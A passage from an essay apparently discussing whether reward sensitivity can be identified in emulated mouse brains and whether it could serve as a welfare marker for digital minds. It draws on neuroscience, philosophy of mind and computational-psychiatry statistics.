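Experiments on living mice already use interventions to study value signals. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* recorded 5,109 neurons across the striatum of eight mice and concluded that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create value signals in some of the recorded neurons. This is stronger evidence for a causal role than a correlation in an undisturbed brain. But the values came from a fitted Q-learning model, so the result depends on how well that model describes the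 mice.

Interventions can also mislead researchers who have complete access to a system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They had a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

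They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two games. These transistors implement simple functions, such as adding numbers, that have no particular connection with any game, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were special to Donkey Kong.

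Correlations were just as misleading. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly related to that brightness. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors found components that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both signals were real and important, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processed information.

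A synapse in the emulated mouse might affect βρ as indirectly as an adding circuit affects Donkey Kong. For example, weakening a synapse in the visual system could make it harder for the mouse to tell the options apart. Its choices would become less consistent and the fitted βρ would fall, even though the mouse valued the reward as much as before.

However, finding ρ is a more limited aim than understanding a whole processor. Jonas and Kording wanted their methods to reveal the chip's organisation without a hypothesis about it. They accept that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that a hypothesis with the right structure would be fairly easy to test. Researchers who predict that doubling one input will double βρ and leave ε unchanged are better placed than those who damage parts at random and see what stops working.

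Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. For anhedonia, one team could build several simulated brains and secretly weaken the reward signal in one, dopamine release in another and the consistency of choice in a third. A second team would then try to identify each fault. If the second team often failed, its methods would not be trustworthy on an emulated mouse, where no one knows the right answer in advance.

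### Separating reward sensitivity from inverse temperature

Restoring normal choices would not prove that the researchers had found the fault. Choices depend only on the product βρ, so doubling the reward signal would raise that product from 3 to 6 whether the mouse had a low ρ or a low β. A mouse with a low β would then value rewards twice as much as a healthy mouse does, which would offset its tendency to choose haphazardly.

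An emulation would let researchers intervene between valuation and choice. Two anhedonic mice could both have a βρ of 3, one with a ρ of 0.5 and a normal β of 6, and the other with a normal ρ of 1 and a β of 3. When a healthy mouse's expectations for two options would differ by 0.2, the first mouse's would differ by only 0.1. The researchers could replace the expectation signals entering each mouse's choice circuit with those from a healthy mouse, or send each mouse's own signals to a healthy choice circuit.

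The softmax rule predicts how often each combination would choose the better option:

| Expectation signals | Choice circuit | Mouse with low ρ | Mouse with low β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Its own | 65% | 65% |
| Healthy | Its own | 77% | 65% |
| Its own | Healthy | 65% | 77% |

The mice look identical in the first row, which shows all that anyone could learn from undisturbed choices. They differ in the second row because healthy signals help only the mouse whose own signals were weak. The third row confirms this from the other direction. Access to the emulation would therefore provide information that no number of extra choices could.

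A third mouse might have normal expectations and a normal choice circuit but a weak connection between them. If the researchers put healthy signals directly into the choice circuit, the mouse's choices would become normal, just as they would in a mouse with a low ρ. But its stored expectations and prediction errors would be normal, so the fault would count as a low β in the learning equations. The researchers would therefore have to check the signals at both ends of the connection.

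Exchanging signals also requires two brains with matching neurons. Two mice are wired differently, so a pattern of activity that means "option A is worth 0.2 more" in one might mean nothing in the other. The comparison would be much easier between two versions of the same emulation, such as one from before and one from after simulated stress that caused anhedonia. Without such a pair, the researchers would need to translate signals between the two brains, and a translation error could look like a difference in ρ. Even within one brain, ρ has no natural unit in the model, so a value of 0.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another value, such as the same mouse's earlier ρ or another mouse's.

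### If the emulation learns in a different way

The emulated brain may not store anything like Q. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores only a preference, W, for action 1 over action 2. After each choice, it updates the preference by

change in W = α(2R − 1)(a − P)

where R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2, and P is the probability of choosing action 1. The learning rate α was 0.17. If P is 0.5 and the learner chooses action 1, a reward raises W by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085, and a missing reward lowers it by the same amount.

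This learner comes to choose the better action without recording how good either action is. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could still fit a Q-learning model to its choices and calculate a Q for each action on every trial. When they simulated neurons that followed only P, the standard test classified 38% of them as value neurons. A strong preference for action 1 goes with a high Q for action 1 and a low Q for action 2, so the firing of these neurons should correlate with both Qs. But because firing is noisy, often only one correlation was significant, and the neuron seemed to follow the value of a single action.

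Reward sensitivity can't be separated from α in this learner, because halving the effect of every outcome would halve the changes in W, exactly as halving α would. Q settles at a level that depends on ρ, but the preference keeps growing on average, though more and more slowly, as long as one action is better rewarded. Fitting the basic model would still produce a value for ρ, but that value would probably depend on how long the session lasted.

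Changing the rewards for both actions together can help reveal this. If both actions are rewarded more often, neurons that track the value of either one should change their firing once the mouse has learned, while neurons that track only the mouse's preference between them should not. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore look for neurons whose firing is related to both the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities. In their simulations, this test identified 32% of the true value neurons and wrongly included only 5% of the preference neurons.

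Real brains seem to mix these quantities. Among the neurons that Shin and colleagues linked to the value of an action, 26% to 63%, depending on the region, also tracked the sum of the two values, and 13% to 43% tracked the difference. So even if the emulated mouse stores Q, the researchers may have to calculate it from the activity of many neurons, each of which also carries other information.

A brain can also learn without changing its synapses. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, on many related reward problems. They then fixed the strength of every connection. The networks could still learn new problems of the same kind because their activity carried information about earlier choices and rewards from trial to trial.

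How quickly such a network adapts once trained depends on all its connections together and on what has happened recently, so no single stored number is its learning rate.

The researchers could still measure how quickly such a network learned by comparing two copies, one with an extra reward and one without, but the result might depend on how often the odds changed.

An emulation with fixed synapses could therefore in principle learn about rewards during a session if its activity lasted from one trial to the next.

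Living animals and people may not follow the standard models closely either. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks to choices in reward-learning tasks. The networks predicted the choices better than standard learning models did, so the choices must contain patterns that those models miss. Nassar and Gold showed that leaving part of the learning process out of a model can bias the estimates of the parts that remain.

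The researchers could fit a small network to the emulated mouse's choices alongside the basic model. If the network predicted the choices much better than the model did, it would be too early to search for the neural basis of ρ, because the fitted ρ might be compensating for something the model lacks. But the network would also only describe behaviour, so its units would not necessarily correspond to anything in the emulated brain, and the researchers would have to test them in the same way as Q and δ.

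### Comparing the emulation with real mice

Even if all of these tests succeeded, their results might be true only of the emulation, which could include wrong guesses by its builders. The researchers therefore need evidence from the original mouse, and they have to collect it before mapping the brain, because current mapping methods destroy it. Before preserving the brain, they could record the mouse's choices and dopamine activity in the same tasks they planned to give the emulation.

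They could no longer test an intervention on that mouse, but they could test it on others. If doubling the reward signal doubles βρ in the emulation, strengthening the same pathway with light or a drug should raise βρ in living mice with similar symptoms. This is a fair test only if the builders did not use the results of these experiments to adjust the emulation, because an adjusted emulation would match those results whether or not it had the right mechanism.

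In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) of the Carboncopies Foundation propose a broader set of comparisons. For the network, they suggest measuring how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced, how closely the firing of different neurons is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. For an emulated person, they suggest standard tests of memory, language, planning and attention. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people change strategy when feedback changes.

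These tests check whether the emulation matches the original, not whether it scores well. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, an emulation of an anhedonic mouse should respond to rewards as weakly as the mouse did, and a healthy response would suggest that something had gone wrong.

None of the tests Linssen and Koene describe is designed to measure reward sensitivity, so an emulation could do well on all of them and still have the wrong ρ. They acknowledge that no agreed set of tests exists and that even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that losing a biological body could change a person's needs and desires, and suggest testing people immediately after emulation. If the emulated mouse no longer gets hungry normally, it might show little interest in food even if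 its reward circuits are an exact copy.

The simulation software can also affect the result. It calculates neurons' activity in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially. The researchers could check for this by halving the step and measuring βρ and ε again. If βρ rose from 3 to 4 when only the step had changed, part of the mouse's apparent anhedonia would have come from the software.

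## What a reading would say about an emulation's welfare

Even if researchers ruled out software errors and showed that an emulated mouse has a low reward sensitivity (ρ), they would not know whether the mouse was suffering. The emulation might feel nothing, and if it does feel something, a low ρ might not mean that it feels bad.

### From functional states to experience

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a way to prevent suffering in digital minds, called Access Monitor Prevent. Builders would create an advanced digital system only if they could tell what its experiences were like. They would then monitor its functional states, which are internal states defined by their causes and effects, and keep it out of any associated with suffering in humans. Saad and Bradley count an experience as suffering if it is unpleasant and, other things being equal, bad to cause.

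Access depends on the "dancing qualia" argument, which Saad and Bradley adapt from David Chalmers. In this thought experiment, scientists replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job, while the person looks at a red apple. If the finished silicon brain saw the apple as green, then at some point the experience must have changed a good deal between two brains that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts. The scientists could switch those parts back and forth, and the apple would look red, then green, then red again. But the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the person would keep reporting an ordinary red apple. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person with a normally working mind could miss such a change. They conclude that the silicon brain's experience, if it has any, is probably similar to the original's.

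A digital system passes the test if the laws of nature allow a gradual series of brains between it and a normally functioning human, all with the same functional organisation, even if nobody ever carries out the replacement. This is a weaker claim than functionalism, the view that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Saad and Bradley wanted to avoid relying on functionalism because many experts reject it.

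The argument works best for large differences. Saad and Bradley accept that it cannot rule out small ones, since we would not expect a person to notice them. This limits what the argument can show about mood, because a change from contentment to mild gloom is much harder to notice than an apple changing colour. If the change were spread evenly over ten replacements, each would account for only a tenth of it. So the argument does not rule out that a digital brain is somewhat sadder than the original while having exactly the same ρ.

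Others doubt that an emulation would have experiences at all. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that computation is a description that someone with experiences has to impose on a physical process. On this view, a computer can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) discusses a narrower objection, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If it does, an emulation might have to copy processes inside each neuron to be conscious. The dancing qualia argument answers neither objection, because its conclusion applies only to systems that are conscious. If *The Abstraction Fallacy* is right, researchers could still learn something about depression in living mice from a low ρ in an emulated mouse, but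 it would give them no reason to worry about the emulation.

### Why the proposal favours brain emulation

A brain emulation copies the functional organisation of a brain by design, down to some level of detail. Machine-learning systems are not designed to resemble a human brain, so few if any are likely to pass the test. Saad and Bradley therefore think that people who want to build digital minds have a moral reason to prefer emulation.

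They admit that their rule is restrictive. It would forbid superintelligent systems with non-human designs, which may make developers less willing to adopt it. Builders also could not check a new system by constructing the series of brains between it and a human, because some of those brains would themselves be advanced digital systems, which the rule forbids until someone has shown that they pass. The builders would have to establish the connection in theory, using what they knew about neurons and chips.

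For anhedonia, the most important restriction is that the human at the other end of the series must be functioning normally. Saad and Bradley exclude people with psychiatric disorders and people under the influence of drugs, so an emulation of a depressed patient would not qualify. They consider relaxing this restriction for people whose experiences we can learn about in other ways, which seems reasonable for depression because patients can describe how they feel. But they leave non-human animals to future research, so their argument does not yet cover an emulated mouse, which researchers are likely to build long before an emulated patient.

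If the builders did have access, they would need to know what to monitor. Saad and Bradley's candidates include reports, behaviour and any neural signatures of suffering that cognitive science discovers. A low ρ could be such a signature if it reliably accompanied suffering. Saad and Bradley would prefer a stricter rule, under which an emulation could enter only states that clearly indicate the absence of suffering. To satisfy that rule with ρ, researchers would have to show that an emulation with a normal ρ is not suffering.

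### Treating the emulation like the animal

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for animals that can be applied without settling whether an emulation is conscious. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is also wrong to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy and suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

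Leaving out the pain system would conflict with Access Monitor Prevent in its original form. An emulation without a pain system no longer has the functional organisation of a normal brain, so builders lose their reason for thinking its experiences are like ours. In practice, researchers might still be able to study reward in an emulated mouse without a pain system, but they could not study anhedonia in one without a reward system.

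Under Sandberg's principle, researchers who emulated an anhedonic mouse should assume, even before measuring ρ, that the emulation may be as badly off as the mouse was. The measurement itself could make things worse. Running the emulation 100,000 times from a saved state gives a very precise estimate of its preference, but if each run lasts two simulated seconds, the runs add up to about 56 hours of possible misery. With 1,000 runs, the total would be about 33 minutes, and the estimate would still be precise enough for many purposes, with a margin of error on the log odds of about 0.15 instead of 0.015.

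Sandberg points out that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers have a duty to look after. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it would also be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" who need expensive computing and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

### The claim that emulation makes suffering measurable

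*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is much more confident. It argues that Eon Systems' embodied fly turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of "empirical measurement", especially since mouse and human brains are the next targets. It also cites three experiments on genetically modified mice (the Doogie, PDE4B and ARHGAP11B mice), which it says establish that the emotional life of a more intelligent brain depends on how the brain became intelligent, not on the intelligence itself. It coins the term "Mousing" for creating something that can suffer, as a means to an end, without taking responsibility for the kind of existence it has.

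The fly brain model supports this claim only weakly, because it has no ρ or mood to measure. The mouse experiments concern living animals, and even if the preprint's interpretation of them is correct, they do not show which variable in an emulation would correspond to suffering. Emulation clearly lets researchers measure the activity of the simulated neurons, but they would still need independent evidence that a particular pattern of activity goes with feeling bad.

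The idea of "Mousing" does not depend on the claim about measurement. A laboratory that deliberately emulated a depressed mouse to study it would be creating something that might suffer. Researchers already do something similar when they stress living mice to produce symptoms of depression.

### Low reward sensitivity without suffering

When researchers measure ρ with food, a full stomach can lower it and hunger can raise it. An alarm based on a low ρ for food would therefore tend to go off for a contented mouse and miss a starving one.

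Sedation could also produce a false alarm, because a drowsy animal may respond weakly to rewards without being in distress. The virtual painkillers that Sandberg recommends might do the same, if Huys and colleagues are right that opioids mainly change ρ. A drug that relieved an emulation's pain could then also change the number researchers were using to check its welfare.

Faults in the emulation, such as insensitive taste receptors or missing connections deeper in the brain, could also explain reduced reward sensitivity. *Lower reward sensitivity in frontostriatal stroke* reports that people with strokes affecting the frontal cortex and striatum are less sensitive to rewards. Participants earned five points for choosing the correct one of two coloured squares and had to adapt when the correct colour changed. The study also considered the influence of depression, which can follow a stroke,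 so damage and low mood may both contribute. Researchers would likewise have to separate the effects of damage and low mood in an emulation made from a patchy scan.

Researchers could avoid some of these false alarms by testing several kinds of reward, since a full stomach should not make warmth or company less rewarding. A damaged striatum or a sedative, like depression, might affect every kind of reward, so researchers would have to check for the damage or the drug directly.

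### Suffering with normal reward sensitivity

Anhedonia is a loss of pleasure, while suffering, as Saad and Bradley define it, has to be unpleasant. If each hour of a mouse's life were scored from −10 for agony to 10 for delight, with 0 for neither, a healthy mouse might have ten hours at 4 and the rest at 0. If its ρ halved and its pleasures halved with it, those ten hours would fall to 2. Its life would be worse, and someone who cared about its welfare should regret the change. But no hour would contain any suffering, so a programme that aimed only to prevent suffering would have no reason to intervene.

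Suppose the healthy mouse keeps its ten good hours and spends the other fourteen in pain, at −6. The pain need not lower its ρ. It might learn about sugar as quickly as before and choose it just as consistently. In the mood models, too, two people can respond identically to rewards while one has a much lower baseline.

Among their suggestions for reducing suffering, Saad and Bradley consider shifting an emulation's whole emotional scale upwards, so that every event feels better than it would to a human but the differences between events stay the same. In the happiness equation, this would raise the baseline, w₀, and leave the effect of each reward unchanged. An emulation with this adjustment could therefore have exactly the same ρ as one without it, even if the first was never unhappy and the second nearly always was.

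Some forms of distress might even raise ρ. An animal going through withdrawal may want a drug intensely, and if Berridge is right that 'wanting' can occur without 'liking', a strong effect of reward on choice does not guarantee pleasure.

Using ρ as a target would create a further risk, because a laboratory that had to report a healthy value could strengthen the reward signal until the number looked right. If fear had caused the low value, the inspectors would then have lost their only sign of it. Chomanski emphasises that emulations would be vulnerable because anyone with access to the computer could alter or erase them. He thinks this is mainly a problem for institutions, and that several competing ones would protect emulations better than a single central authority.

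### How informative an alarm would be

These cases show how ρ could mislead, but a marker can be useful even if it sometimes fails. We don't know how often it would fail in emulations. The best available guide is human data, but using it assumes that ρ relates to mood in an emulation roughly as it does in people. That assumption is especially doubtful for mice. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* notes that rodents often need a different ratio of rich to lean rewards before they show a human-like bias, so researchers could not simply apply a human cutoff to a mouse.

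Direct access to an emulation should remove most of the noise that weakened the correlation of −0.101 between ρ and symptoms of low motivation and interest in the online study by Pike and colleagues. Parameter recovery for ρ in the reward-bias task was 0.459, so if the errors are unrelated to symptoms, the correlation with the true ρ would be

−0.101 / 0.459 = −0.22

The square of this correlation is about 0.05, so a perfect reading of ρ would account for about 5% of the variation in these symptoms. An emulation with a ρ one standard deviation below average would be expected to have symptoms 0.22 standard deviations above average. But 95% of such cases would fall between 1.7 standard deviations below average and 2.1 above it, a range that includes nearly everyone.

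The correlation of −0.22 probably overstates the relationship, because the estimate from inside Pike and colleagues' model was close to zero, though too imprecise to rule out −0.22. Errors in the questionnaires could make a real relationship look weaker, but correcting for them would make little difference. If the questionnaire scores had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be −0.25, which would account for 6% of the variation.

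The pooled studies of patients give an idea of how reliable an alarm would be. Pike and Robinson found that inverse temperature (β) was 0.215 standard deviations lower in patients than in controls. Most of these learning models cannot separate β from ρ, so the same difference may apply to the quantity researchers read from an emulation. If it does, and both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to go off for the lowest 10% of healthy emulations would go off for about 14% of depressed ones.

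If 200 out of 1,000 emulations were depressed, the alarm would go off for 29 of those 200 and for 80 of the 800 healthy ones. An emulation that set off the alarm would have a 26% chance of being depressed, up from 20% before the test. If the alarm did not go off, the chance would fall only to 19%.

The table repeats the calculation for larger differences. The second row assumes that noise hid as much of the patients' difference as it did in the reward-bias task. The third uses the difference in response bias from an earlier meta-analysis, which is a measure of behaviour rather than a fitted parameter. The difference in the last row is hypothetical.

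| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Depressed emulations that set off the alarm | Chance of depression after an alarm | Chance of depression without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.215 | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.47 | 21% | 34% | 18% |
| 0.644 | 26% | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 76% | 66% | 6% |

Repeating the test on the same emulation would not improve these figures, because the calculation already treats the reading as exact. The errors remain because some healthy individuals have a low ρ and many depressed ones have a normal ρ. The figures could also be worse. Pike and Robinson's simulation analysis found almost no difference in β, and if that is right, researchers would learn nothing from the alarm.

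Whether a rise from 20% to 26% matters depends on what the researchers would do about it. If the response is easy, such as pausing the emulation or giving it a more comfortable environment, a 20% chance of depression is probably reason enough, and someone who takes Sandberg's principle seriously would have acted before the reading. The reading would change a decision only for researchers whose threshold for acting lay between 20% and 26%.

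### Comparing an emulation with itself

The best defense of ρ is that these calculations compare different individuals when they should compare the same individual over time. People's sensitivity to reward may differ for many reasons unrelated to depression, such as temperament or how seriously they take a game with small prizes. A person with a resting heart rate of 50 could be healthy, but a doctor would want to know why it had been 70 last month. A fall in one emulation's ρ might likewise be informative even if its absolute value was not. Pike and colleagues similarly suggest studying changes within each person.

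How much this helps depends on how much ρ fluctuates for other reasons. Suppose, though nobody has shown it, that becoming depressed lowers an individual's ρ by 0.215 standard deviations, the same as the difference between groups. The best retest reliability that Mkrtchian and colleagues found for reward sensitivity was 0.68, which leaves 32% of the variance for changes within a person, or a standard deviation of about 0.57. A fall of 0.215 is still small by comparison. With a well-measured baseline and an alarm that goes off 10% of the time in healthy periods, the chance of depression would rise from 20% to 31% when the alarm went off.

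A reading could be more informative for an emulation because researchers can control more of its circumstances. They could test it each time at the same level of hunger, at the same simulated time of day and after the same recent rewards. If this reduced the ordinary fluctuations to 0.2, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of depression from 20% to 51%. The 0.2 is only illustrative, but researchers could measure the real figure by following a healthy emulation for a few simulated weeks.

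Practice is a more serious complication. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, sensitivity to rewards and punishments rose almost threefold between the first session and a second one three days later, then stabilised. The learning rate for rewards fell over the same period. The participants may have understood the task better and chosen more consistently, which would raise both sensitivities together. That seems more likely than money becoming three times as valuable to them in three days. A researcher who used the first session as a baseline could easily mistake practice for an improvement in mood, or miss a real decline that practice had hidden.

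With an emulation, researchers could avoid this by testing a copy each week and never giving the main emulation the task, so that no copy would have practised it before. But each test would create another mouse that might be suffering, and the researchers would have to decide whether to keep it running or delete it afterwards.

There is little direct evidence so far that ρ follows mood within one individual. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that reward signals changed after therapy in some patients, but the evidence was borderline. An emulated person would allow a better test, because researchers could ask the person about their mood each time they measured ρ. Sandberg expects that the first useful evidence about whether software can suffer will also come from asking a human emulation how it feels. If the emulation's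 reported mood and ρ rose and fell together over many weeks, a later fall in ρ would be a reasonable warning sign for that emulation, even when it could not answer.

The biological original provides another baseline. If a mouse had a normal ρ just before its brain was preserved and its emulation has a low one, something has gone wrong, either in the copying or in the emulation's new life. This comparison requires good records of the original. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, recordings of neural activity are scarce and incomplete even for worms and flies. Records of the original's choices would be easier to collect.

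Neither baseline would reveal misery that was there from the beginning. An emulation of an anhedonic mouse might match the original perfectly and have the same low ρ every week, so an alarm that responds only to change would not go off.
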